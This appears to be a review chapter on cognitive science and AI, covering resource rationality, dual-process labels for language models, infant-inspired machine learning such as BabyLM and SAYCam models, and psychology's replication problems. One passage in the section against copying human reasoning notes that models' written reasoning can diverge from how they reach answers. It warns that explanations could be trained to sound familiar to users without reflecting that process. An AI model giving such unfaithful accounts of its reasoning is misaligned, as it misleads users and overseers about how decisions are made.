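Resource rationality, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out fully in 2020, treats many biases as the result of using limited thinking time well. It assumes that the mind uses whichever procedure gives the highest value of

expected benefit of the result − cost of the thinking.

An arbitrary number can pull people's estimates towards it. Suppose someone starts from a number that is 64 away from the right answer, and each step of thought halves the remaining distance. They lose 1 point for each unit of error and 6 points for each step. The first three steps reduce the error by 32, 16 and 8, so they are worth taking. The fourth would reduce it by only 4, so a sensible person stops with an error of 8. If the penalty were 10 points per step, they would stop a step earlier, with an error of 16. In 2018 Lieder and colleagues found this pattern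 in an experiment. People's estimates stayed closer to the starting number when the penalty for time was higher, and moved further from it when the penalty for errors was higher.

In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) explain that recent proposals for aligning AI have adopted the theory because people have limited mental abilities and may not even have rational preferences. For example, someone may keep the default pension plan because comparing forty others would take a weekend. An assistant that assumes unlimited thinking would infer that they liked the default best, while one that accounts for the effort of thinking would treat the choice as weak evidence and might offer a short comparison. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues follow the same logic when they propose giving more weight to decisions that people thought about for longer. Benthall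 and Lujan contribute a mathematical framework that can include how a person forms memories, whereas standard models of decisions under uncertainty assume that people update their beliefs perfectly.

In an experiment, researchers can set the penalties for time and errors, but an assistant has to guess how much each matters to the person. If the penalties are 2 points per unit of error and 12 per step, the person in the example stops in the same place. The assistant therefore can't tell from their behaviour whether they care a lot about errors and find thinking hard, or care little and find it easy. This is another example of the limits on inferring values from behaviour. A researcher with enough freedom to choose the penalties could make almost any behaviour look rational.

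Lieder and Griffiths's theory also doesn't settle whether the assistant should act on the estimate the person gave or the one they would have reached with more time. It only explains why the two differ. Stopping early may have been sensible for the person, but a computer can take the next ten steps with almost no effort.

### "System 1" and "System 2" in language models

Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced the labels "System 1" and "System 2" around 2000, and Daniel Kahneman made them famous in 2011. System 1 is fast and automatic, while System 2 is slow and takes effort. In the usual example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, and some then check the sum and correct their answer to 5 cents.

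AI researchers now often call a language model's immediate answers System 1 and its step-by-step reasoning System 2. The comparison fits in one important respect. Like people, models generally do better on problems with several steps when they reason before answering, but they take longer. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so writing 500 tokens of reasoning before the answer gives it about 500 times as much computation and lets it build on intermediate results.

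Much of the psychology does not apply to language models. People get an automatic answer whether they want it or not, and deliberation may then overrule it. In a language model, the same network produces both the quick answer and the reasoning, and a developer or user can often choose how much reasoning it does. Human deliberation depends on working memory, which holds only a few items, while a model can refer back to thousands of words. Tiredness also weakens people's deliberation but has no direct equivalent in a model.

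The labels can also suggest that the slow answer is wiser or more human. Psychologists dispute this even for people, since experts' quick judgements can be excellent and careful thought can be used to justify a prejudice. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning made language models' predictions of people's gambles more idealised but not much more accurate. *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the reasoning steps a model writes out frequently differ from the computation that produced its answer.

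Psychologists disagree about dual-process theory. Critics object that speed, effort, awareness and accuracy don't reliably vary together, so these features don't divide thinking into two kinds. Kahneman described the two systems as useful fictions. For language models, the terms "short answer" and "long answer" would describe the difference with fewer assumptions.

### AI that reasons like its users

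Keswani and colleagues argue that developers should be able to build AI that reasons as its users would with enough time and information, and that explains this reasoning truthfully. In one of their examples, a hospital uses AI to decide which dying patient gets a kidney. A doctor there might want the AI to reason as the doctor would when calm and rested, not just to reach similar decisions through unfamiliar reasoning.

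Current methods mostly learn from people's choices and not from their reasons. Even models that people can inspect often treat a decision as a sum of points for each factor. When researchers interviewed people about such decisions, many described rules with cut-offs instead. Someone might ignore a patient's age below 70 and give it great weight above that. A points system could match most of this person's choices and still treat a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old differently, which the person never intended.

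To find out what users want, the researchers surveyed 150 Americans and excluded eight who had answered unusually quickly or slowly. They described three kinds of AI to the participants. The first could not explain its decisions. The second explained them accurately but reasoned in a way that could feel foreign. The third explained them accurately and reasoned like "a thoughtful, informed person". The researchers told participants that all three were equally accurate, and 87% could imagine situations in which they would prefer the third.

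Participants then chose between the three AIs for each of 16 tasks. A clear majority preferred humanlike reasoning for only five, which included advice on moral dilemmas, bail decisions and military targeting. They leaned towards machine reasoning for fixing software, assessing investment risk and spotting card fraud, and towards the AI that gave no explanation for weather forecasts and scheduling meetings.

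The researchers also asked how much various qualities would increase people's trust in an AI, on a scale from 0 to 5, when the stakes were low and when they were high.

| Quality of the AI | Average increase from low to high stakes |
|---|---|
| Gives a clear explanation | 0.80 |
| Corrects errors the user would tend to make | 0.76 |
| Is accurate and reliable | 0.65 |
| Lets the user adjust how it decides | 0.55 |
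| Decides as the user would with enough time and information | 0.37 |

Higher stakes therefore raised the importance of similar reasoning less than that of any other quality. For self-driving cars and kidney allocation, just over a quarter of participants called similar decisions essential, and about another quarter called them very desirable. When participants ranked six systems for these uses, they even placed a humanlike system they could not adjust above an equally clear machine-like system they could adjust.

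The survey's wording probably helped the humanlike option. "Thoughtful" and "informed" are compliments, and the description refers to a sensible person in general, not to the participant. The ranking described the machine-like systems as reasoning in a way "very different" from what the participant would want, or used similar terms. People were judging imaginary systems, and some may have formed a preference only when asked. The survey supports the claim that many people like the idea of humanlike reasoning for moral and life-or-death decisions, but not that they would choose it in practice or that it would serve them better.

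Other studies that Keswani and colleagues cite involve more realistic decisions. Dermatologists trusted an AI for diagnosing skin cancer more when its explanations overlapped with their own. Military medics said they would hand decisions to colleagues who accepted somewhat more or less personal risk than they did, but many would not do so if the colleague favoured patients from their own group. An AI may therefore not need to match a user's reasoning closely if it avoids reasons the user finds unacceptable.

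### The case against copying human reasoning

Critics argue that trust should depend mainly on how well a system performs. The survey assumed that the systems were equally accurate, but real systems may not be, and a good decision matters more to a patient waiting for a kidney than whether the doctor finds the reasoning familiar. Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria. They see no reason in principle why humanlike reasoning must be less accurate, and they cite early work in which it was sometimes at least as accurate.

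An AI that reasons differently from its user can be a more useful check than an equally accurate one that reasons the same way. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 1% of cases. In the 9% where only the doctor is wrong, the AI's disagreement gives the doctor a reason to look again. If the AI copies the doctor's reasoning perfectly, both are wrong in the same 10% and the doctor gets no warning. So the more an AI resembles its user, the less its agreement shows that the user is right. In practice, people don't always use such warnings well, and Keswani and colleagues note that the evidence on whether teams of people and AI do better is mixed.

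People also seem to want an AI both to follow their reasoning and to correct it, and these aims conflict. More than half of the participants considered it essential or very desirable that the AI correct their systematic errors. An AI can do both only if someone decides which parts of the user's reasoning are errors. Keswani and colleagues describe a hiring manager who claims to value varied educational backgrounds but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. They suggest showing the manager the conflict and asking how to resolve it. This respects the manager's authority, but it leaves out the applicants, who may have good reason to object to either answer.

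Familiar reasoning could also make people trust a system too much. If a language model's explanations don't reliably reflect how it reaches its answers, developers could train it to explain them the way the user would, even though it reaches them some other way. The dermatologists' trust rose with the overlap in explanations, but trust is useful only if it is higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Until developers can verify how a system makes decisions, a safer first step is to test whether explanations in users' own terms help them catch its mistakes.

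## From research on infants to machine learning

The theories of learning and reasoning described so far mostly concern minds that already work well. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one to simulate an adult's. He hoped the starting program would be simple, and compared a child's brain to a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Turing had tried to teach one such machine, but admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

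Machine learning has since followed part of this plan, but language models still learn from far more words than children do. Leading models train on trillions of words. Children have heard only about 50 million by the age of five, when their grammar is close to an adult's, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). One trillion is 20,000 times that number. Developmental scientists have offered engineers records of what children see and hear, ideas about the order and motives of their learning, theories about what they know from the start, and tests of what they have learned. All of these carry assumptions about children, some of which may be wrong, while others may be true of children but not help a machine learn.

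### Learning words from children's videos

Researchers record what infants see by fitting small cameras to their heads. For the SAYCam video collection, three infants each wore a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from one of these infants to test how many words a fairly general learning method could learn.

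Their program had one network for video frames and another for the words people spoke. Each turned its input into a list of numbers. Training made the two lists more similar if the words and the frame came from the same moment, and less similar if they did not. The objects in the frames were not labeled. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the trained program chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

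A learner can therefore link many words to objects just by associating sights with sounds. But the program struggled to name objects in unfamiliar scenes, as Mao notes in an article for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics. Its task was also easier than a child's in one respect, because its transcripts already separated the words, while an infant has to find them in continuous speech. A follow-up, *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input* (2025), found similar learning with recordings from all three children.

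In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with all 478 hours of SAYCam. They transcribed the speech and used existing vision models to remove clips where the words did not match the picture, which left 138 hours. Those vision models were trained on far more pictures than any infant sees, so the filtered data did not reflect only a child's experience. The researchers then trained a "baby model" with about 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, and trained it further on the kinds of task in the test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

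| | All tasks | Matching a word to one of four pictures | Counting up to 12 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 32 | 25 | 8 |
| Baby model | 64 | 32 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 94 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 88 | 95 | 69 |
| Adults | 93 | 92 | 99 |

The baby model counted better than GPT-4o but matched words to pictures barely better than chance. This test was probably harder than Vong and colleagues', because the wrong pictures showed things with similar names or related meanings. Parents also often talk about things that are out of view, but this mismatch can't be the main problem, because the word score rose by only 2 points when Wang and colleagues replaced the parents' speech with accurate captions written by GPT-4o. NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) announces a competition to do better at this kind of learning.

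### A child's share of words

A similar competition for text, the BabyLM challenge, began in 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

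The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90%. For the 2026 round, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). The best English score in that track was 80.75% in early May, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

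Models do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists argue about. To turn "The boy who is smiling can sing" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front. A child who had learned to move the first auxiliary verb would say "Is the boy who smiling can sing?" Children rarely make this mistake, although they hear few sentences that would rule it out. The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded that children must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider. Small language models have no such constraints, and those trained on up to 50 million words did little better than chance at forming questions.

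Bazin and colleagues conclude that the challenge has not refuted Chomsky's argument, although some researchers claim that language models have. The challenge hasn't confirmed the argument either, since a different network might succeed. Wilcox (2025) gives the organisers' more positive view of the first round, that models learned robust grammatical patterns from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in a psychologically plausible way.

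Training on the way adults speak to children gave models no consistent advantage in learning grammar. A model trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as one trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites similar results for French and German. Adults often point at things or follow a child's gaze while talking, so their speech may help children in ways that a transcript doesn't record. Alternatively, the networks may learn differently than children do.

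The word limit also makes the models' training look more like a child's experience than it is. A child hears each sentence only once, but many entrants trained their models on the same text repeatedly, and ten passes through 100 million words add up to a billion. The organisers introduced a maximum of ten passes in the 2025 round. No new entry in that round's 100-million-word track matched the best version of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, on the overall average reported in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025).

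### Starting small

Children hear simpler sentences first. In 1993 the psychologist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in artificial sentences, some as complicated as "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network failed when it trained on the full mixture from the start, but succeeded when Elman began with simple sentences or limited its memory to a few words and gradually extended it. He suggested that young children's poor memory might help them learn language. But in 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported that similar networks learned at least as well from the full mixture.

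In 2009 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues named the general method curriculum learning. It has been the most popular approach in BabyLM, but Charpentier and colleagues found that changes to the network or its training goal worked better. Entrants have ordered text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical complexity, without consistent gains. Methods that adapt to the model's progress have done better. The 2025 entry with the best language scores in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and its training hid words the model predicted poorly more often than words it predicted well.

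Curricula help more when a beginner would otherwise get no useful feedback. If a robot must make ten correct moves in a row to earn a reward, and has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. If it starts two moves from the goal, it will succeed about once in four, and the trainer can then gradually move the starting point back. A language model gets feedback on every word, even in a difficult sentence, which may be why a curriculum makes less difference to its training.

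An easy start also doesn't help a learner that can't build on what it has learned. *BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents a curriculum of eight levels in which a program must work out what changed between two pictures. The hidden rules combine simple steps, such as moving a shape up and then rotating it, and later levels combine more of them. A program must score 80% to move up a level. All seven methods tested got stuck on the first or second level, partly because they failed to identify the simple steps that recur in later levels.

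### Curiosity as a reward

Children also choose what to learn about. In 2007 Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz gave preschoolers a toy with two levers. Children who had only seen both levers pressed together, and so couldn't tell what each one did, kept playing with it longer than the other children did.

Basic temporal-difference learning, described in the last section, gains nothing from exploration that brings no reward. Designers can add a reward for curiosity:

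total reward = ordinary reward + η × (predicted observation − actual observation)²,

where η sets how much curiosity counts. The program earns more when something surprises it. As its predictions improve, the extra reward shrinks and it has a reason to look elsewhere.

In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues used a reward of this kind to train a program that made progress in *Super Mario Bros.* without receiving any points from the game. A year later, Yuri Burda and colleagues used a related method to beat the average human score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points.

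Curiosity can also trap a program that is rewarded for its prediction errors. If it comes across a television showing random static, its predictions never improve, so it can keep collecting the reward by watching. One remedy is to reward the *fall* in prediction error. If studying a toy cuts the error from 10 to 6, the program receives a reward of 4. Watching static leaves the error at 10, so the program receives nothing. However, progress is harder to measure than error, and many tasks don't need the extra reward. In 2019 Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues found that, across a wide range of Atari games, curiosity methods that did well at *Montezuma's Revenge* offered little advantage over making occasional random moves.

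### Building in objects and agents

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants start with core knowledge of objects, agents, number and space, whereas Turing compared a child's brain to a mostly blank notebook. She says infants expect an object to hold together, to move along a continuous path, and to affect other objects only by touching them. Elman and others replied that general learning could produce these expectations in a brain with the right structure. Many engineers are also sceptical of built-in knowledge. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods with more computing power repeatedly outperform hand-built knowledge.

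A designer can build the idea of objects into a network's structure without giving it facts about particular objects. An ordinary network may describe a whole scene with one long list of numbers. The designer can divide that list into slots, one for each object, and make the network apply the same rules of motion to every slot. If a scene has three objects, each in one of ten positions, there are 1,000 possible arrangements. A network with slots only has to learn how one object moves from each of the ten positions and how objects affect each other when they meet. This design assumes that the world consists of separate, lasting things, so it works better for solid objects such as billiard balls than for smoke.

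A designer can build the concept of an agent into a system by adding a component that explains movement in terms of a goal, much as inverse planning does. If a figure has always gone around a wall to reach a ball, this component predicts that it will go straight to the ball once the wall is gone. A network without this component might predict the usual detour.

### A world model trained on children's videos

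In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (April 2026), Aw, Kotar and colleagues tested how much a network could learn about the physical world without built-in concepts such as "object". They trained it mainly on 868 hours of head-camera video, equivalent to roughly three months of waking life, from 34 children aged about five months to five years.

The network learned by filling in missing parts of pictures. It received one complete frame and a random 10% of the small squares that make up a second frame, recorded a fraction of a second later. It then had to predict the rest of the second frame, and training minimised

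average of (predicted frame − actual frame)².

The first frame shows what everything looks like, and the few squares from the second indicate how the objects and the camera have moved. The network has to combine the two to make good predictions.

The researchers then tested the trained network by making small changes to its input and comparing its predictions before and after. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they could move one small square of it. If the network predicted that the rest of the cup would move too while the table stayed still, they counted everything that moved together as one object. To judge depth, they measured how far each point shifted between two side-by-side views, since nearer things shift more. They gave the network no labelled examples of any of these tasks.

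| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Following a point as it moves | Competitive with models trained on labelled examples for real video, slightly worse for computer-generated video |
| Judging which of two points is farther away | Over 90% correct |
| Separating objects from their surroundings | About as good as some models trained on a large labelled collection, but worse than the best one |
| Predicting what happens when a hand moves an object | Close to 100% correct in almost every category |

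The last test was fairly lenient, because a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting picture was, and the network was given the hand's final position. The other results are more impressive. A network trained on only 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most tasks. This held even when the network went through the video once, in the order the child had experienced it, so order made little difference here too.

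The learning method mattered much more. When Aw and colleagues hid the same share of both frames, the network did substantially worse. V-JEPA 2, a leading video model with a different training goal, did well on the hand test after its usual training but not after training on the children's video. Since a child's experience was enough for only some networks, what a designer builds into a network still matters.

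Aw and colleagues describe their position as a compromise. The network's structure, its learning method and the procedures for querying it are fixed in advance, while everything it represents about the world comes from experience. They see this as evidence against the view that infants need extensive innate concepts. But their procedure for finding objects already treats whatever moves together as one object, which is close to Spelke's principle that objects hold together. The network only had to learn which things move together. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution could have built similar procedures into the brain. If so, their disagreement with defenders of innate concepts is partly about whether to call such a procedure knowledge.

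The study also doesn't show that infants learn this way. Aw and colleagues had no children's results on the same tasks to compare with the network's. The network learned to judge depth early in training and to separate objects much later, but they warn that this order partly reflects how hard each test was. Spelke's evidence includes experiments with four-month-olds, who are younger than any child in the recordings. The network's results also don't cover agents or number, the subjects of two of her other systems.

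### Surprise as a test

Because the network processes only two frames at a time, it also can't show object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. Psychologists study this in infants with a method called violation of expectation. They show an infant a possible event and an impossible one, and measure how long the infant looks at each. If infants look longer at the impossible event, researchers infer that it surprised them.

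In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen swinging back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge. They then put a box behind it. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box. In the impossible event, it swung all the way down, as though the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the impossible event.

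The infants may have looked longer at the full swing because they knew the box was still there. But the full swing also contained more movement, and they had seen it before the box appeared. Infants sometimes look longer at familiar things they have not finished taking in. The original researchers found no such preference when the box was out of the screen's path, which counts against the simplest versions of these explanations. Critics later reported that the effect depended on how long infants had watched the screen beforehand. Researchers can't tell from looking time alone whether an infant is surprised, interested or still working out what they saw, and some infant findings have been hard to repeat.

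Researchers adapt the method to machines by showing a video model pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, and treating its prediction error as surprise, much as a curiosity reward does. The model's score is the share of pairs in which the impossible clip produces more surprise, so guessing scores 50%. Prediction error has the same weakness as looking time, because a clip with more movement may be harder to predict whether or not it is possible. Test designers therefore try to match the clips in each pair so that they differ only in whether the order of events makes sense.

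In 2022 Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind used this kind of test to compare networks with and without built-in representations of separate objects. After as little as 28 hours of animated video, the network with these representations made clearly larger prediction errors on impossible events than on possible ones, while similar networks without them did not. But in 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta found that a version of V-JEPA, which has no built-in object representations, scored almost perfectly on a widely used test after training on large amounts of natural video. Such representations seem to reduce the data a network needs, but a network can pass without them.

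Interpreting even a perfect score requires assuming that a network's prediction error corresponds to an infant's looking time, which is a linking hypothesis like those discussed earlier. Shah and colleagues point out that a related measure for text, based on the probability a model assigns to each word, varies considerably between models, and that larger models don't necessarily predict people's reading times better. Similarly, a network that makes more accurate predictions could be a worse model of an infant.

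### Comparing models with children

Tests for older children usually record answers instead of looking times, which makes comparison with models easier. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks covered mathematics, vocabulary, understanding sentences, completing visual patterns, rotating shapes mentally, and working out what characters in a story believe or feel.

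The children's test adapted to each child, so they did not all answer the same questions. To put them on one scale, the researchers used a formula that is, in its basic form, the same logistic curve as the two-option choice rule:

P(correct) = logistic(child's ability − question's difficulty).

A child whose ability is 1 above a question's difficulty answers it correctly about 73% of the time. The full version of the model also allows for lucky guesses.

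Larger models tended to struggle with the same tasks as children, but they matched children less closely than one group of children matched another. Within a task, models and children matched only weakly in which problems they found hard. Children were relatively good at addition and bad at fractions, while models had most trouble counting objects in a picture. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, while models found solid ones easier. All the models, including GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored close to chance on mental rotation. Stronger models have come out since, and Tan and colleagues note that specialised networks can already solve such problems.

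They also compared wrong answers, because two test-takers can have the same score for different reasons. They measured the difference between the models' and children's answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when both give the same mixture of answers. Suppose 60% of children answer a question correctly, 30% choose B, and 5% each choose C and D. If a model swaps the percentages for B and D, its accuracy is still 60%, but the divergence is about 0.45. In mathematics, sentence understanding and the story task, the smallest models' answers were most like those of less able children, who were often younger. There was no such trend in vocabulary or visual patterns.

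A model can have an ability and still score low on a test of it. In preliminary tests, one small model's vocabulary score ranged from 48% to 84% depending on how the researchers worded the prompt.

Turning a child's test into text can change what it measures. Dhole (2026) had GPT-5.2 write multiple-choice versions of 19 classic experiments for *BABYREASONINGBENCH*, with 11 questions for each, and gave them to two small models from the BabyLM challenge. The model trained on 10 million words averaged 52%, and the one trained on 100 million averaged 54%. On questions about working out causes from evidence, the model trained on fewer words got nine right and the other got two. Results for single tasks are very uncertain because each task has so few questions, all variations on one original.

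One of the 19 experiments shows the problem with a written version. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Baillargeon found that 15-month-olds looked longer when someone searched for a toy in a place that didn't match what that person had seen. Psychologists took this as a sign that infants can track another person's false belief. The small models got 82% and 91% on the written version. But an infant has to notice who saw what, which is stated in the text. A model only has to give the more likely ending a higher probability, and it could do this if it had learned that characters in stories usually look for things where they left them. Dhole did not give the written questions to children, so the scores can't show whether the models reason like them.

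Extra practice can also change what a test measures. Wang and colleagues adapted their test from the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of assessments for children up to three and a half that American researchers released in 2025. They replaced its cartoons with images from the SAYCam videos and its eye tracking with multiple choice. A child taking the original gets a few practice questions at most. The baby model trained on about 12,000 examples of matching objects by the direction they face, and then scored 96% on that task. It did little better than guessing on two tasks it had not practised, although it had practised similar ones: naming the number of objects at a glance and picking which of two pictures a sentence describes. Its high scores therefore show what it can learn from thousands of examples of a task, whereas a young child who passes has learned the skill some other way.

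The adult results in Wang and colleagues' table show that the questions have clear answers, but not how well a two-year-old would do on them. The researchers have begun testing children online and expect this to take a couple of years.

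## How far the psychological findings can be relied on

Comparing a machine with children, or correcting raters' judgements for a known bias, makes sense only if the published findings about people are right. Some published effects may not exist, and others are much smaller than the first studies suggested. Even a real effect may hold only for certain people, or only in the conditions of one experiment.

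### Repeating the experiments

A replication repeats a study with new participants to see whether the result holds. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports replications of 100 studies that three leading psychology journals published in 2008. The original researchers had reported an effect in 97 of them. A replication succeeded if it found an effect in the same direction that was statistically significant, meaning that an effect at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time if there were nothing to find. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the replications should have succeeded, but only 35 did. The average effect size, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 in the original studies to 0.20 in the replications.

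Half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated (21 of 42), compared with a quarter of those in social psychology (14 of 55). This is mildly reassuring for AI designers, since most of the findings they borrow concern judgement, learning and memory.

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested whether findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 would replicate. About 49% did, both overall and in the 58 psychology papers. In psychology, the median correlation fell from 0.29 in the original studies to 0.11 in the replications. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one variable that the other accounts for, so this share fell from about 8% to about 1%.

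The higher success rate doesn't show that psychology has improved since 2008, because the two projects drew on different journals, and Tyner and colleagues found no clear trend by year of publication. The rate also depends on the definition of success, ranging from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions. The most generous definition pools the old and new data, so it includes the original result in the evidence used to check that result.

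First estimates of an effect tend to be too high because journals prefer positive results. Suppose a treatment raises people's scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and a study compares two groups of 50. With groups this small, the result is significant only if the measured effect is about 0.4 or more, which happens in about one study in six. If journals publish only those studies, the published estimates will all be at least twice the true effect. Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) call this the "winner's curse" in *How can we make sound replication decisions?* and cite evidence that effects are considerably smaller in studies whose researchers registered their plans in advance.

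A failed replication doesn't prove the original finding wrong, since the new study may have missed the effect by chance or changed something important. Davis-Stober and colleagues also cite researchers who think that a healthy science should produce many results that don't hold up, because it takes risks. That may be true of psychology, but a developer who builds a finding into a product needs that particular finding to be right.

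Some well-known effects have held up when retested. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014) tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, and ten replicated consistently. These included people's tendency to shift their estimates toward an arbitrary number they have been shown. The two clear failures were claims that briefly seeing a flag or money changes people's political attitudes.

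Developers therefore need to check findings one at a time. For example, Horter and colleagues' method for giving less weight to biased ratings covers 29 biases. If one of these biases is weak or absent in real raters, the method could give too little weight to sound judgements.

### Effects that survive but shrink

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. 72% chose the certain option when they saw the outcomes described as lives saved, but 22% did when they saw the same outcomes described as deaths.

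For a difference between two percentages, researchers often use an effect size called Cohen's *h*:

*h* = 2 arcsin √0.72 − 2 arcsin √0.22 = 2.03 − 0.98 = 1.05.

A 1998 meta-analysis, which combined the results of many studies, put the framing effect at *d* = 0.31. Cohen's *d* is the usual measure of the difference between two groups' average scores. Percentages of people choosing an option can be converted to *d* only roughly, and the original percentages give about 1.2 to 1.4, depending on the method. The change of measure therefore can't explain the fall to 0.31. A *d* of 0.31 corresponds to roughly 56% of people choosing the certain option under one description and 44% under the other.

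Liu and colleagues list later evidence on this effect and others in HumanStudy-Bench, their test of simulated participants.

| Finding | Original study | Later studies and meta-analyses |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer certainty when outcomes are gains, and a gamble when they are losses | *h* = 1.05 | *d* = 0.31, *d* = 0.52, *h* = 0.97 |
| People offer a partner more money when the partner can refuse the deal | *d* = 1.58 | *d* = 0.40, *d* = 0.39, *h* = 1.12 |
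| Students think their peers are more comfortable with campus drinking than they are themselves | *d* = 1.31 | *d* = 0.44, *d* = 1.04, *d* = 0.70 |

The shrinkage is uneven. One later study of framing found an effect almost as large as the original, while the 1998 meta-analysis combined many different questions, some of which probably affect people less. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, a replication database entry, records four attempts to repeat findings from the 1981 paper, all successful. Other researchers got mixed results when they tried the disease question during the COVID-19 pandemic. The effect seems real, but its size depends on the question.

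Anyone who wants to correct for the effect needs to know its size. Suppose 60% of raters choose the safe option when a question describes it as a gain, and a developer assumes that a neutral description would give a result halfway between the gain and loss versions. Using the original gap of 50 points, the developer would subtract 25 and conclude that only 35% prefer the safe option. Using a gap of 12 points, the developer would subtract 6 and conclude that a majority, 54%, prefer it.

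Inflated effect sizes in the original studies also affect tests of AI. HumanStudy-Bench scores a model partly on whether its simulated effect sizes match the published ones, so a model that produced a smaller but more accurate effect would score lower.

### Helpers, hinderers and machine common sense

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the infants could reach for either character, 26 of 28 chose the helper. Many psychologists took this as a sign that people begin to judge others' behaviour in their first year.

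The finding soon appeared in plans for AI research. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018) described a possible DARPA project to build systems that learn about the world as children do. Researchers would test these systems against abilities that infants show by 18 months. These included working out whether someone is helping or hindering, and learning whom to reach for. Gunning cited Hamlin's research for both, but warned that the ages and the grouping of abilities were uncertain.

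Hamlin later helped to organise a much larger replication, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, in which Lucca, Yuen and colleagues tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and analysed data from 567. Only 49% preferred the helper, about what chance would produce.

*Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), a commentary by one of the researchers involved, gives two main explanations for the failed replication. The original result may have been a false positive, or the new videos may not have brought out a real preference, perhaps because they were too fast. The project tested many infants but used only one set of videos.

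Both explanations are a problem for a machine test based on the finding. If infants have no such preference, the test would penalise a system for behaving like an infant. If they do have one, psychologists don't yet know how to show it reliably, so engineers can't be confident that their version of the test measures it.

*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* tested whether people anticipate someone's actions differently depending on what that person knows. The eye movements of 703 adults showed the predicted difference, but those of 521 toddlers did not. The toddlers may lack the ability, or the task may have been too hard for them. This uncertainty makes it risky to use toddlers as the standard for a machine's understanding of other minds.

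However, large infant studies can succeed. An earlier project in 67 laboratories confirmed that infants prefer speech directed at babies to speech between adults, though the effect size was 0.35, about half the average of 0.67 in previous research.

### Whose psychology

In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that psychologists had been drawing conclusions about humanity from an unusual minority, people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They cited an analysis of leading journals in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12% of the world's population.

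Some behaviour does vary greatly between societies. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. American players usually offer close to half and often refuse low offers. Henrich found that the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered about a quarter on average, and their partners almost always accepted. A negotiating assistant that had learned only from Americans would wrongly predict that the Machiguenga would often refuse low offers.

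Language models may have the same bias, because much of their training text comes from Western countries. In 2023 Mohammad Atari, Henrich and colleagues compared a GPT model's answers to an international survey of values with those of people in dozens of countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's, with a correlation of −0.70. Developers have since replaced that model, and the figure may not describe current ones, but it is a reason to check simulated participants separately in each country where researchers want to use them.

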